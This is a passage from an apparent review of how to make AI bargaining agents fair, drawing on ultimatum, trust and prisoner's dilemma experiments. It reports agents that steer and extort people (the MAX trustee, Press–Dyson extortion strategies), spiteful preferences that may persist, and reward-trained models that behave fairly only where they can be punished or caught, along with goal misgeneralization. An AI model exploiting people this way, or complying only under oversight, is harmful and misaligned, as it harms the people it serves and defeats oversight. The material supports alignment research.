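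Niszczota and Antoniou saw no reliable difference for low offers, but they found that people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer above half from a language model than from a person. They suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. Participants were also no more opposed to a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf than to that person refusing it. However, people who approve of a refusal may not give up their own money to make one.

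### Stakes, entitlement and rules

Larger stakes make punishment more expensive for the person who punishes. In *Money talks*, each proposal gave the participant either half the sum or a fifth of it. Participants refused 56 per cent of the low offers when stakes were small and 38 per cent when they were large. The paper's averages imply that they also refused about 6 and 4 per cent of the even splits. On a sum of 10, a proposer would therefore expect these payoffs:

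| Offer | Small stakes | Large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 10 | 3.52 | 4.96 |
| 5 out of 10 | 4.70 | 4.80 |

A selfish agent limited to these two offers would be fair when stakes were small and unfair when they were large. The second difference is far too small to rely on with 28 participants, but it illustrates how a modest fall in refusals can reverse the agent's choice. Andersen and colleagues used much larger sums in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) and found that rejection rates approached zero as stakes rose. This is a serious problem for the punishment-anticipating design, because the agent would be least fair in the bargains that matter most. An inequity-averse agent avoids the problem if its guilt rises in proportion to the stakes, as it does in the Fehr–Schmidt function.

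*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026) reviewed 31 articles on what else changes people's responses. Responders who had worked to earn the sum rejected unequal offers more often than those who had been given it. Responders set a higher threshold for acceptance when they expected higher offers on average, and were more willing to accept low offers when they expected offers to vary more. Those with a good alternative were more likely to refuse. An agent could face all of these changes while dealing with the same people, for example if its customers heard what a competitor was offering.

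Changing the rules can move the curve even for a responder who doesn't care about fairness. In Fu and colleagues' game, two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made the offers in stages one and three, and the second player made the offer in stage two. Each stage of delay cut the first player's points to 60 per cent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

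If both players want only points, the first can get everything in stage three, which is worth 36 after two discounts. The second player therefore has to offer 60 in stage two, which is also worth 36 to the first player after one discount, and keeps 40, worth 16. So in stage one a selfish second player refuses anything below 16, although the same player would accept 1 point in a one-shot ultimatum game. An agent that learned its acceptance curve from one-shot games would make offers too low for this player to accept.

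### When the agent changes the people

Collecting data can itself change how people behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five ultimatum game experiments. Participants who learned that their choices would train an AI changed those choices to teach it to be fair. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people dividing $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. The same researchers had already reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people would give up earnings to do this.

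An agent trained on such choices would overestimate how often people ordinarily refuse. If the data showed the strict curve but the agent later dealt with the tolerant people, it would offer 4 and lose 0.70 units per deal, while its partners would gain. However, Treiman and colleagues also found that the change persisted after the training ended. The people who supply the data may therefore become stricter, and the agent's estimate would then be more accurate for them than for everyone else.

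Other experiments suggest that dealing with unfair machines could make people less willing to punish. In the four experiments of *AI-induced indifference*, with 2,425 people in total, participants who received an unfair allocation from an AI were less likely to act prosocially towards other people afterwards than those who received one from a human. In the first experiment, fewer of them paid to punish an unfair person. The paper attributes this to people blaming an AI less, which reduces their wish to punish injustice. If the effect lasts and spreads, an unfair agent could weaken the punishment that keeps every punishment-anticipating agent fair. But people can also become stricter by example. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that people's rejections of unequal offers changed after they had learned another person's preferences.

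Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, simulated a population of people who play the ultimatum game and tend to copy whoever earns more. Artificial agents try to make them fairer by offering each person the least that person will accept, which rewards people for demanding more, and by accepting high offers more readily than low ones. When a tenth of interactions involved artificial agents, the population could end up in any of three states, depending on how people behaved at the start. People could become fair to everyone or remain selfish. They could also make reasonable offers and accept them from artificial agents, but demand so much that they refused offers from one another. This third state could not occur if the artificial agents had a 50% chance of accepting an offer of exactly half and a greater chance of accepting anything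 higher.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, come closest to comparing the two designs. In their model, 100 people make offers and another 100 receive them. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the sum, and receivers demand at least half or at least a tenth. People again copy high earners. The researchers then added three kinds of artificial agent: a proposer that always offers half, a receiver that always demands half, and a proposer that knows each receiver's minimum and offers exactly that.

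The always-fair proposers increased fairness the least. When people almost always copied the higher earner, these proposers had no effect by themselves, and about 58 strict receivers were needed to make both populations fair. The proposers that predicted the lowest offer each receiver would accept worked better than both, and fewer of them were needed to sustain fairness, although they behave just as a selfish agent with perfect predictions would.

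An always-fair agent offers half to every receiver, even one who would accept a tenth, so people gain nothing from it by demanding half, and those who do lose the low offers that other people make. A predicting agent offers half only to receivers who insist on it. Suppose 100 human proposers each offer a tenth and there are *M* predicting agents. A receiver who demands half collects 0.5 × *M*, and one who accepts a tenth collects 0.1 × (100 + *M*), so demanding half pays more once *M* exceeds 25.

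An agent that exploits people who ask for little can teach them to ask for more, which is an argument for the punishment-anticipating design that its defenders might not expect. The argument depends on strong assumptions. The model's people have no sense of fairness and learn only from earnings, and its agents never misjudge a threshold. Anyone who doesn't learn keeps getting a tenth. Real people already refuse low offers, so they may have much less to learn from an agent that makes such offers.

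### What a fairness motive has to measure

An inequity-averse agent has a different weakness. It works out its guilt by comparing what it gets with what others get, but it may see only units of money, time or goods that are worth different amounts to different people. Suppose it divides 10 tokens, each worth 3 to the person and 1 to the agent. An equal split of the tokens gives the person a value of 15 and the agent 5, and an agent that only counts tokens would miss this gap of 10. Giving the person 2.5 tokens would equalize the value at 7.5 each, but it would lower the total from 20 to 15, so a designer might well prefer the equal split of tokens.

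Errors of this kind can also determine whether the agent gives anything. If a token is worth *a* to the agent and *b* to the person, giving one away costs the agent *a* and narrows its lead by *a* + *b*. An agent that can divide freely will give only if

β > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The threshold is one half when the token is worth the same to the agent and the person. It falls to a quarter when the token is worth three times as much to the person, and rises to three-quarters when it is worth three times as much to the agent. An agent with a β of 0.4 would therefore give 2.5 tokens in the example if it measured their value correctly, but none if it assumed they were worth 1 to each side.

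The designer also has to decide whose payoffs the agent compares with its own. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, guilt depends on the agent's average lead over everyone in its reference group. Suppose that the agent is ahead of all the others in a group of *n*. Giving a unit to one person narrows its lead over that person by 2 and over each of the others by 1, so the total falls by *n*. Averaged over *n* − 1 people, this reduces guilt by β × *n*/(*n* − 1). Giving is worthwhile only if

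β > (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To share, an agent needs a β above one half in a pair, two-thirds in a group of three and nine-tenths in a group of ten. An agent with a β of 0.6 shares equally with one other person but gives nothing when there are two. A designer who widened the reference group to make the agent consider more people could end up with an agent that helps none of them.

People sometimes consider whether a deal is fair to those who have no say in it. The three-person game in *Agency matters!* had a passive third player. When a human's offer was fair to the responder but unfair to this player, the median responder accepted it only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when it was fair to both. An agent that compares its payoff only with the other bargainer's would miss unfairness to a third person. If it is bargaining for someone else, it also has to decide whether to treat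 that person's payoff as its own. Guilt about a wealthy client being ahead might make it give away the client's money, while guilt about being ahead itself makes little sense if it keeps nothing.

Even with perfect measurements, an equal division may be the wrong rule. Suppose a person did four-fifths of the work behind a sum of 10 and will refuse less than 8. A punishment-anticipating agent that has learned this offers 8 and keeps 2. For an inequity-averse agent, the same deal is worth 2 − 6α, so with an α of 0.5 its reward is −1 and it prefers no deal. Its designer could have it compare each share with what the person earned or needs, but would then have to give it a way to measure effort or need and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

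### Training a language model on a chosen utility

Designers of language models can't simply write α and β into the reward and expect the model to apply them everywhere. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested how far a chosen utility carries over to new situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of their two agents learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. The examples for one agent maximized its own payoff. Those for the other maximized a Kantian utility, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow:

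(1 − κ) × (payoff given what the agent expects the other to do) + κ × (payoff if the other used the agent's own strategy).

Lu and colleagues set κ to one half. Unlike inequity aversion, the formula does not include the other player's payoff. Consider a one-shot, simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the agent is certain its partner will defect. To a Kantian agent, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. An inequity-averse agent defects, because cooperating would give it 0 and its partner 5.

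The ultimatum game reverses the contrast. If everyone offered 20 out of 100 and everyone accepted, a player equally likely to have either role would average 50, the same as if everyone split equally. Only refusals would lower the average, so a Kantian agent has no objection to unequal offers. In theory, it makes them and accepts any it receives.

Both trained agents offered an even split every time, although neither had seen an ultimatum game in training. The self-interested agent's offers were at least consistent with its low estimate of how often others would accept less. Its decisions as a responder were not consistent with self-interest, because a refusal left each player with 10 points and accepting any of the offers below would have earned it more. The table gives the percentage of responders who said they would accept each offer.

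| Responder | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 96 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 96 | 54 |
| Self-interested agent | 100 | 96 | 14 | 0 |
| Kantian agent | 67 | 66 | 26 | 2 |

The self-interested agent refused most offers of 20 and took 10 instead. Training on one game had changed its behaviour in another, but its utility function doesn't explain the direction of the change. Lu and colleagues also fitted a general utility function to each agent's choices. The self-interested agent had a β of 0.22 and a κ of 0.17, when both should have been zero. The Kantian agent's κ was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5, but it also had an unintended β of 0.44. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had a β of 0.61, so some of this guilt may be left over from its original training.

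Lu and colleagues then asked the agents about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. Both agents said it was right to save more lives, but they differed in how willing they were to buy a car that would do so, on a scale from 0 to 100. The self-interested agent averaged 87.5 for a ride with a coworker and 20 for a ride with a family member. The Kantian agent averaged 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest responding to personal stakes and a Kantian rule treating everyone alike. The claim about self-interest is doubtful, because the self-interested agent's willingness to buy a car that always protected its passengers was 0 with a family member on board. A self-interested agent should have rated that car highest. GPT-4o had also given similar answers for coworkers and family before fine-tuning (71 and 66), so the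 training may explain little of the Kantian agent's consistency.

The last test was a pricing game between two competing sellers, with three runs of 300 rounds for each pair of identical agents. The competitive price was 1.473, and a monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged 1.925. One version of the instructions emphasized long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

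| Sellers | Long-run profit | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The Kantian agents charged the least under both sets of instructions, and the wording affected them least, which is encouraging for a designer worried about changing conditions. Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt, but their own formula favors higher prices. A seller who considers what would happen if its rival set the same price would choose the monopoly price, because that is best for both sellers. With κ at one half and the demand curve from the experiment, two sellers who maximized the Kantian utility in a single round would each charge about 1.71. The trained agents charged less than this under both instructions, and less than the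 competitive price under one of them.

Customers benefited from the discrepancy because the utility function gives their losses no weight. An inequity-averse seller that compared its profit only with its rival's would also ignore those losses, since two sellers that both charge the monopoly price earn the same profit.

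## Which agent can be exploited, and which exploits

An agent that predicts people well can also influence them. A punishment-anticipating agent has a reason to do so whenever that would increase its reward. An inequity-averse agent gains less from exploiting people, but may be easier for them to exploit.

### One model of people, two objectives

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) came close to comparing the two designs directly. In each round of its ten-round trust game, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to a trustee. The experimenters triple whatever the investor sends, and the trustee chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. Investors can punish a stingy trustee by sending less in the next round.

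First, 232 people played as investors with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network on these games to predict how much a person would invest next, then used the network in place of people to train two artificial trustees by reinforcement learning. One, called MAX, had a reward equal to whatever it kept. The other, FAIR, was rewarded only after the last round, and its reward was minus the difference between the two players' total earnings.

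MAX then played with 209 new people and FAIR with 155. MAX, a punishment-anticipating agent, repaid generously at first so that people would send more later. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent of the tripled sum to encourage them. It cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee.

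FAIR had to influence people too. If the investor sends *I* units, the trustee must return 2*I* − 10 for both players to earn the same in that round. For example, returning 10 after an investment of 10 leaves each player with 20, and returning 30 after an investment of 20 leaves each with 30. If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, the investor earns more even if the trustee returns nothing. FAIR therefore made large repayments after small early investments, like MAX, and later repaid in proportion to what people sent. The final gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with MAX or the random trustee.

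A fairness objective changed what the agent used its influence for, but the agent still steered people. Unlike an inequity-averse agent, FAIR was not rewarded for its own payoff, so 15 units each earned it the same reward as 30 each.

The influence depended on an accurate model. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and a program had to assign 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials. By timing the rewards, it led people to choose its target square 70 per cent of the time. The same program reached only about 55 per cent against a simple Q-learning algorithm. The stakes were small in all these experiments, with each unit in the trust game worth one cent. People may be more careful with larger sums.

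In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained the two trustees to play against four older language models. MAX earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, which kept investing heavily despite low repayments, compared with an average of 273 from people. It did worse against more cautious investors. Gemini 1.5 finished with 224 units, only 24 more than it would have had by never investing, while MAX earned 205. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing little, but they invested just as cautiously with FAIR, and both sides earned less as a result.

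### Extortion

MAX had to learn how people behave, but William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can take an unfair share in the repeated prisoner's dilemma knowing only that the partner adapts. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describes strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does. Extortionate strategies fix it in favour of the player using them.

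One such strategy never cooperates after its partner has defected. After its partner has cooperated, it cooperates 69 per cent of the time if it also cooperated in that round, and 54 per cent of the time if it defected. The table compares this strategy with an agent that always cooperates and with a generous strategy, which always cooperates after its partner cooperates and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. The figures are long-run average payoffs per round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

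| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates: agent, partner | Partner always defects: agent, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 5.00 |
| Generous | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Extortionate | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |

A self-interested partner does best by cooperating with the extortioner every time, which earns it 1.91 per round instead of 1. It then gets a quarter of the players' combined gain over mutual defection, and the extortioner gets the rest. Press and Dyson point out that a partner who understands this is in an ultimatum game, and can refuse in the hope that the extortioner will give way. An agent with an envy term α above 0.5 would refuse even without that hope, because cooperating would gain it 0.91 per round but leave it 1.82 behind the extortioner.

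Many people also refuse to cooperate with extortioners. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against an extortionate or a generous program, without telling them what kind of opponent they had. The extortioners outscored their partners, but people cooperated with them only 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners. Refusing to cooperate was costly punishment. Someone who cooperated 10 per cent less with the stronger extortioner lost about 1.1 euro cents a round and reduced the extortioner's earnings by about 2.9 cents.

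This resistance may be weakest in the conditions an artificial agent would often meet. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, ran a similar experiment with 256 students and varied the length of the game and whether people knew they were playing a computer. Among people who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Among those who knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did about equally well. The generous program did better whenever people did not know they were playing a computer. An agent that identifies itself as a machine and deals with the same customers for years would therefore have more to gain from extortion than these short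 anonymous games suggest.

Extortion also pays better for players who have more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partner. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. A company's agent with many potential customers may be in a similar position. Without some advantage, extortion can fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

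Two agents that can extort each other may end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, first trained an agent to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against many randomly generated strategies. The agent learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, because the first reliably adapted. Finally, they trained two agents that had learned extortion against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

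The same thing happened when agents learned everything at once, playing half their games against random strategies and half against another learner. If they met only another learner, or were told at the start whom they were playing, they ended up defecting. None of these agents had a fairness term, so this is some of the best evidence that self-interested learners can reach a fair outcome by themselves. But that outcome depends on each agent being able to put pressure on the other. A person who adapts to an agent trained over millions of games may be more like the first agent, which was extorted, than either of the two that learned to cooperate.

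### How others exploit a self-interested agent

The first agent in that experiment could be extorted because it always chose the best response to whatever its partner did. A punishment-anticipating agent can be extorted in the ultimatum game for the same reason. As a responder in a single encounter, it accepts 1 unit out of 10 because rejecting the offer would leave it with nothing. As a proposer, it offers 9 units to anyone it is certain will reject less.

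Most threats are less certain than that. Let *t* be the probability that a person really will refuse anything below 9, and suppose that otherwise they behave like the strict people in the earlier examples, from whom the agent expects 5.40 by offering 4. Giving in leaves the agent with 1 for certain, so it does so only if

1 ≥ (1 − *t*) × 5.40,

or if *t* is at least about 81 per cent. For a demand of 7, which leaves the agent with 3, the figure is only 44 per cent. The agent is therefore most vulnerable to fairly moderate demands that people can make believable. If many copies of the same agent are in use, a customer who finds a threat that works can also tell others about it.

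A patient agent can hold out for better offers from someone it expects to meet again, as the far-sighted learners do in *Decoding fairness*. If it refuses an offer of 1, it loses 1 unit now. If the person responds by offering 5 in every later round, the agent gains 4 more units each time, which is worth 36 units now at a discount factor of 0.9. Refusing is therefore worthwhile even if it has only a 3 per cent chance of working.

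An agent with an α of 1 refuses such offers even in a single encounter. It values 1 unit for itself and 9 for the other player at 1 − 8, or −7, so it prefers no deal. Its acceptance threshold is a third of the sum, so people can't get more than about 6.7 units from it, even with a perfectly believable threat. This protects the agent's share only if people know that it will refuse. Otherwise they may demand 9 anyway, and both sides get nothing.

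### How people exploit guilt

The guilt term provides no such protection, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". They also list as a weakness that the agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions. This is a problem in environments where chance plays a large part, because an agent that compares only earnings can't distinguish bad luck from idleness.

This can discourage people from working. Suppose an agent earns 10 units and has a constant β above one half, so that it shares until both sides have the same. A person who does nothing ends up with 5. If the person works and earns 6, the agent gives them 2, and both end up with 8. The work produces 6 units but leaves the person only 3 better off. Someone who needs at least 4 units to make the work worthwhile would do it on their own, but not when dealing with this agent.

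People can also gain by hiding what they have. If the person already owns 4 units and says so, the agent gives them 3 and both have 7. If the agent believes they own nothing, it gives them 5, so they end up with 9 and the agent with 5. They gain half of whatever they hide. This kind of exploitation is limited because the agent's guilt stops once it believes the two sides are equal.

Experiments suggest that people are willing to exploit a cooperative machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them. People cooperated less only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents.

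Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 people in the United States. In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The table shows the percentage who chose to cooperate.

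| Choice | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the second player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Returning the first player's trust | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, second players return trust if their β is above 0.3, because taking the 100 points gains them 30 and puts them 100 ahead. Three-quarters of Americans acted as if they had at least this much guilt towards a human, but only a third did towards an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. In Japan, the difference between 66 and 56 per cent was not statistically significant, but the sample was small enough that some exploitation of AI remains possible. There is stronger evidence that Americans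 exploited AI agents more than Japanese participants did.

An AI agent that knew these figures could avoid much of the exploitation. Trusting a person earns an average of 0.34 × 70, or 23.8 points, in the United States and 0.56 × 70, or 39.2 points, in Japan. A self-interested agent would trust people in Japan and take the safe 30 points in the United States. An agent with a guilt term but no envy would do the same, because guilt affects it only when it is ahead, and the first player is never ahead in this game. An agent that cooperates without predicting how others will respond is more at risk of being exploited.

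The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers on the 2021 experiments, gave the same explanation in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. She said that if people realize a robot will be "cooperative no matter what", they will use it for their own ends. Her example was self-driving cars, which could get stuck in traffic if nobody ever let them in.

### The cost of envy

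A designer could add envy so that the agent refuses deals that could leave it far behind, but the agent may then refuse too often. In the trust game, an agent with an α of 0.5 loses 50 points' worth of reward whenever someone takes the 100 points. Trusting people in Japan is then worth 39.2 − 0.44 × 50, or 17.2, so the agent takes the safe 30 even though most people there would have returned its trust.

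Envy can also make conflict more attractive. Suppose an agent can accept a settlement that gives it 3 units and the other side 7, or start a dispute that leaves each side with 2. A self-interested agent settles, but an envious agent values the settlement at 3 − 4α, so it prefers the dispute if α is above 0.25, even though the dispute destroys 6 of the 10 units. The fines in Harvest similarly used up much of the reward.

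*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict involving advanced AI, discusses this danger. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. An agent with an envy term fits this definition when it has less than others. It has no wish to harm anyone who has less than it does, whereas an agent with a general taste for harming others would go on harming them even after reaching equality. Macé and colleagues distinguish both from an agent that punishes only to get better treatment later.

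Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less when the other side loses them too. Winning is also worth more to it, because the other side gets less. If the agent is powerful, conflict could be far more harmful than a few failed bargains. They consider spite especially important because an agent is likely to preserve its preferences, so a spiteful preference that forms in training could last.

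Developers might produce such a preference unintentionally, for example by selecting agents for how they do relative to others, because an agent can improve its rank by harming a competitor. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports a similar effect in people. Players who could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive behaved like extortioners, and their partners gave up money to resist. The extortioners still did not become more cooperative, and they came out ahead only because of the bonus. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents for their absolute performance instead. They also warn that an agent trained on people's behaviour may copy their desire for revenge, and that training may not correct an excessive punishment if the threat works so well that the agent never has to carry it out.

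Reducing spite could make an agent easier to exploit, since others may offer it worse deals if they no longer expect it to fight. Macé and colleagues think this effect would be fairly small, partly because others often can't tell how spiteful an agent is. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm. Their reasoning also weakens the case for adding envy as protection. If other parties can't see that an agent is envious, they won't make it better offers, and it will still lose whatever it would have gained from the bad offers it refuses.

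### Combining fairness, prediction and conditional cooperation

Hughes and colleagues thought that a hybrid approach would probably be necessary. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested one in simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022). A selfish learner in their model tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Their alternative learner has two other objectives. It mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

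Both kinds of learner played a repeated game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and gives the other player 2. When two selfish learners played each other, only about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one learner used the combined rule and the other was selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating.

The reason is easiest to see when both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal but low, so the combined learner starts to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It then earns less than its partner, and the fairness objective favours strategies that don't let the partner keep taking advantage. The combined learner ends up making its cooperation depend on what the partner does. Once cooperation earns the selfish partner more than defection, the partner starts to cooperate too. The combined learner uses its partner's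 self-interest to get a fair outcome, which neither unconditional generosity nor ordinary selfish learning achieved reliably.

McAvoy and colleagues also let players switch from one learning rule to the other if the other did better. The selfish rule was unstable in many games when players switched rules much more slowly than they changed strategies, but it had the advantage when both changed at a similar pace. A combined learner may have to accept losses before its partner adapts, so a developer who judged it after a few rounds could wrongly conclude that selfishness works better. The simulations gave each learner exact information about how a new strategy would do against its partner, which an agent dealing with people would have to estimate.

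For such an agent, the guilt term would mainly limit how it uses its predictions. MAX returned nothing in the last round because nobody could punish it afterwards. If an investor had sent all 20 units in that round and the players had been level until then, a trustee with a β above one half would have returned 30 of the 60 units, even without a threat of punishment.

A model of the partner helps where guilt can't, by letting the agent take the safe 30 points when it expects people to exploit its trust, and trust them when most would reciprocate. The model can also help the agent distinguish someone who had bad luck from someone who is idle or hiding what they own, but only if the agent has evidence beyond the person's earnings.

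Conditional cooperation makes it unprofitable to exploit the agent repeatedly, and the agent doesn't need envy for this. Someone who always defects earns 5 per round from an agent that always cooperates, but only 2.23 from one using the generous strategy, which is less than the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Being forgiving reduces the agent's own earnings against a constant defector to 0.69 per round, when it could earn 1 by defecting too. With a good model of its partner, the agent can reduce this loss by detecting when forgiveness has stopped working.

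None of this helps with a very low offer from someone the agent will never meet again. A designer could add an α of 0.75, which makes the agent refuse less than 30 per cent of the sum, or give it a fixed rule to refuse such offers. Both give the same protection in the ultimatum game if people know about them. But the envious agent would also give up 1 unit in other situations to make someone who was ahead lose a little over 2, whereas the rule would apply only to offers. The rule seems safer, although the designer has to decide which offers are too low.

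## Whether punishment during training can instil a fairness motive

A designer might train an agent among partners who punish unfairness, hoping it will develop something like guilt without having guilt written into its reward. Parents count on something similar when they punish a child for taking too much.

Suppose such training produces an agent that offers 4 units out of 10 to people who can refuse. What it offers someone who can't refuse depends on what it learned. If it learned only to predict refusals, it offers nothing. If it acquired a standing tendency to be fair, it still offers 4. If it learned a mixture of the two, it might offer 1 or 2. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* says that people most likely follow norms for a similar mixture of reasons, and suggests measuring the intrinsic part by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards.

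### Why the training reward cannot decide

If everyone the agent meets in training can refuse its offer, an agent that offers 4 to everybody and an agent that offers 4 only to people who can refuse behave identically. Both earn an average of 5.40 from the strict people in the earlier examples, so training does not favour either. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) state more generally in *Norms at a Price* that if two policies behave alike in every episode used for training, any objective computed from those episodes gives them the same value.

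The agent's behaviour elsewhere then depends on inductive bias, a learning method's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Baum and colleagues point out that this bias could favour either policy. Offering 4 to everybody is simpler, because the agent never has to check for a veto. But if a model can already tell who has power over it, using that ability may be just as easy.

Adding people without a veto breaks the tie in favour of the selfish policy. That policy earns 4 more units from each of them, or 0.20 more units per case on average if they make up 5 per cent of the training cases. The trustee MAX learned from mixed games like these and returned nothing in the last round. The designer could reward fairness in cases without a veto, but that would be a hand-built intrinsic reward.

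Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. A person who holds a norm against breaking confidences does not count a profitable deal as a reason to break one, but a large enough gain outweighs a penalty. An agent that has learned that unfairness carries a 5-unit penalty has no reason to pass up an unfair split that gains it 50. They allow that something like a real constraint might still emerge inside a trained network, but claim that the reward does nothing to select for it.

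### Goals that the reward did not select

Networks sometimes acquire goals that their reward did not specify. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on, and so earns little of that reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

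In another of their experiments, which is closer to the fairness problem, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good plan. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, though keys were useful only for opening chests. Fair offers might become a goal in the same way, since in training they are useful only for avoiding a veto.

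An agent rewarded for its own payoff would be misgeneralizing if it went on offering 4 units to someone powerless. Its designer might be pleased, but would be relying on a training failure and could not easily choose which failure occurs. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. Similarly, an agent trained among people who can veto its offers might learn to share equally, to hand over 4 units whatever the total, or to appease whoever seems threatening.

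Even one agent may not have a single learned goal. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, but the policy moved the agent through it every time. Similarly, a fairness tendency could appear in an agent's actions but not in its value estimates, or the reverse.

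Accidental fairness may also be easy to remove. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization. Similarly, if a small proportion of the people in training had no veto, an agent rewarded for its own payoff might learn that it doesn't need to share with them.

Later work suggests that variety alone does not reliably prevent misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents still misgeneralized under domain randomization, the standard method of randomly varying the training environments. Methods based on regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earns, were more robust, though not in every case. If a selfish agent always offers 4, its regret is 4 units whenever the other person has no veto. Regret-based training would therefore tend to concentrate on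 these cases and teach the agent to keep everything. Better methods for making agents pursue their stated reward help a designer who has included a guilt term, but they hinder one who hopes that fairness will arise by accident.

### Habits and crowding out in people

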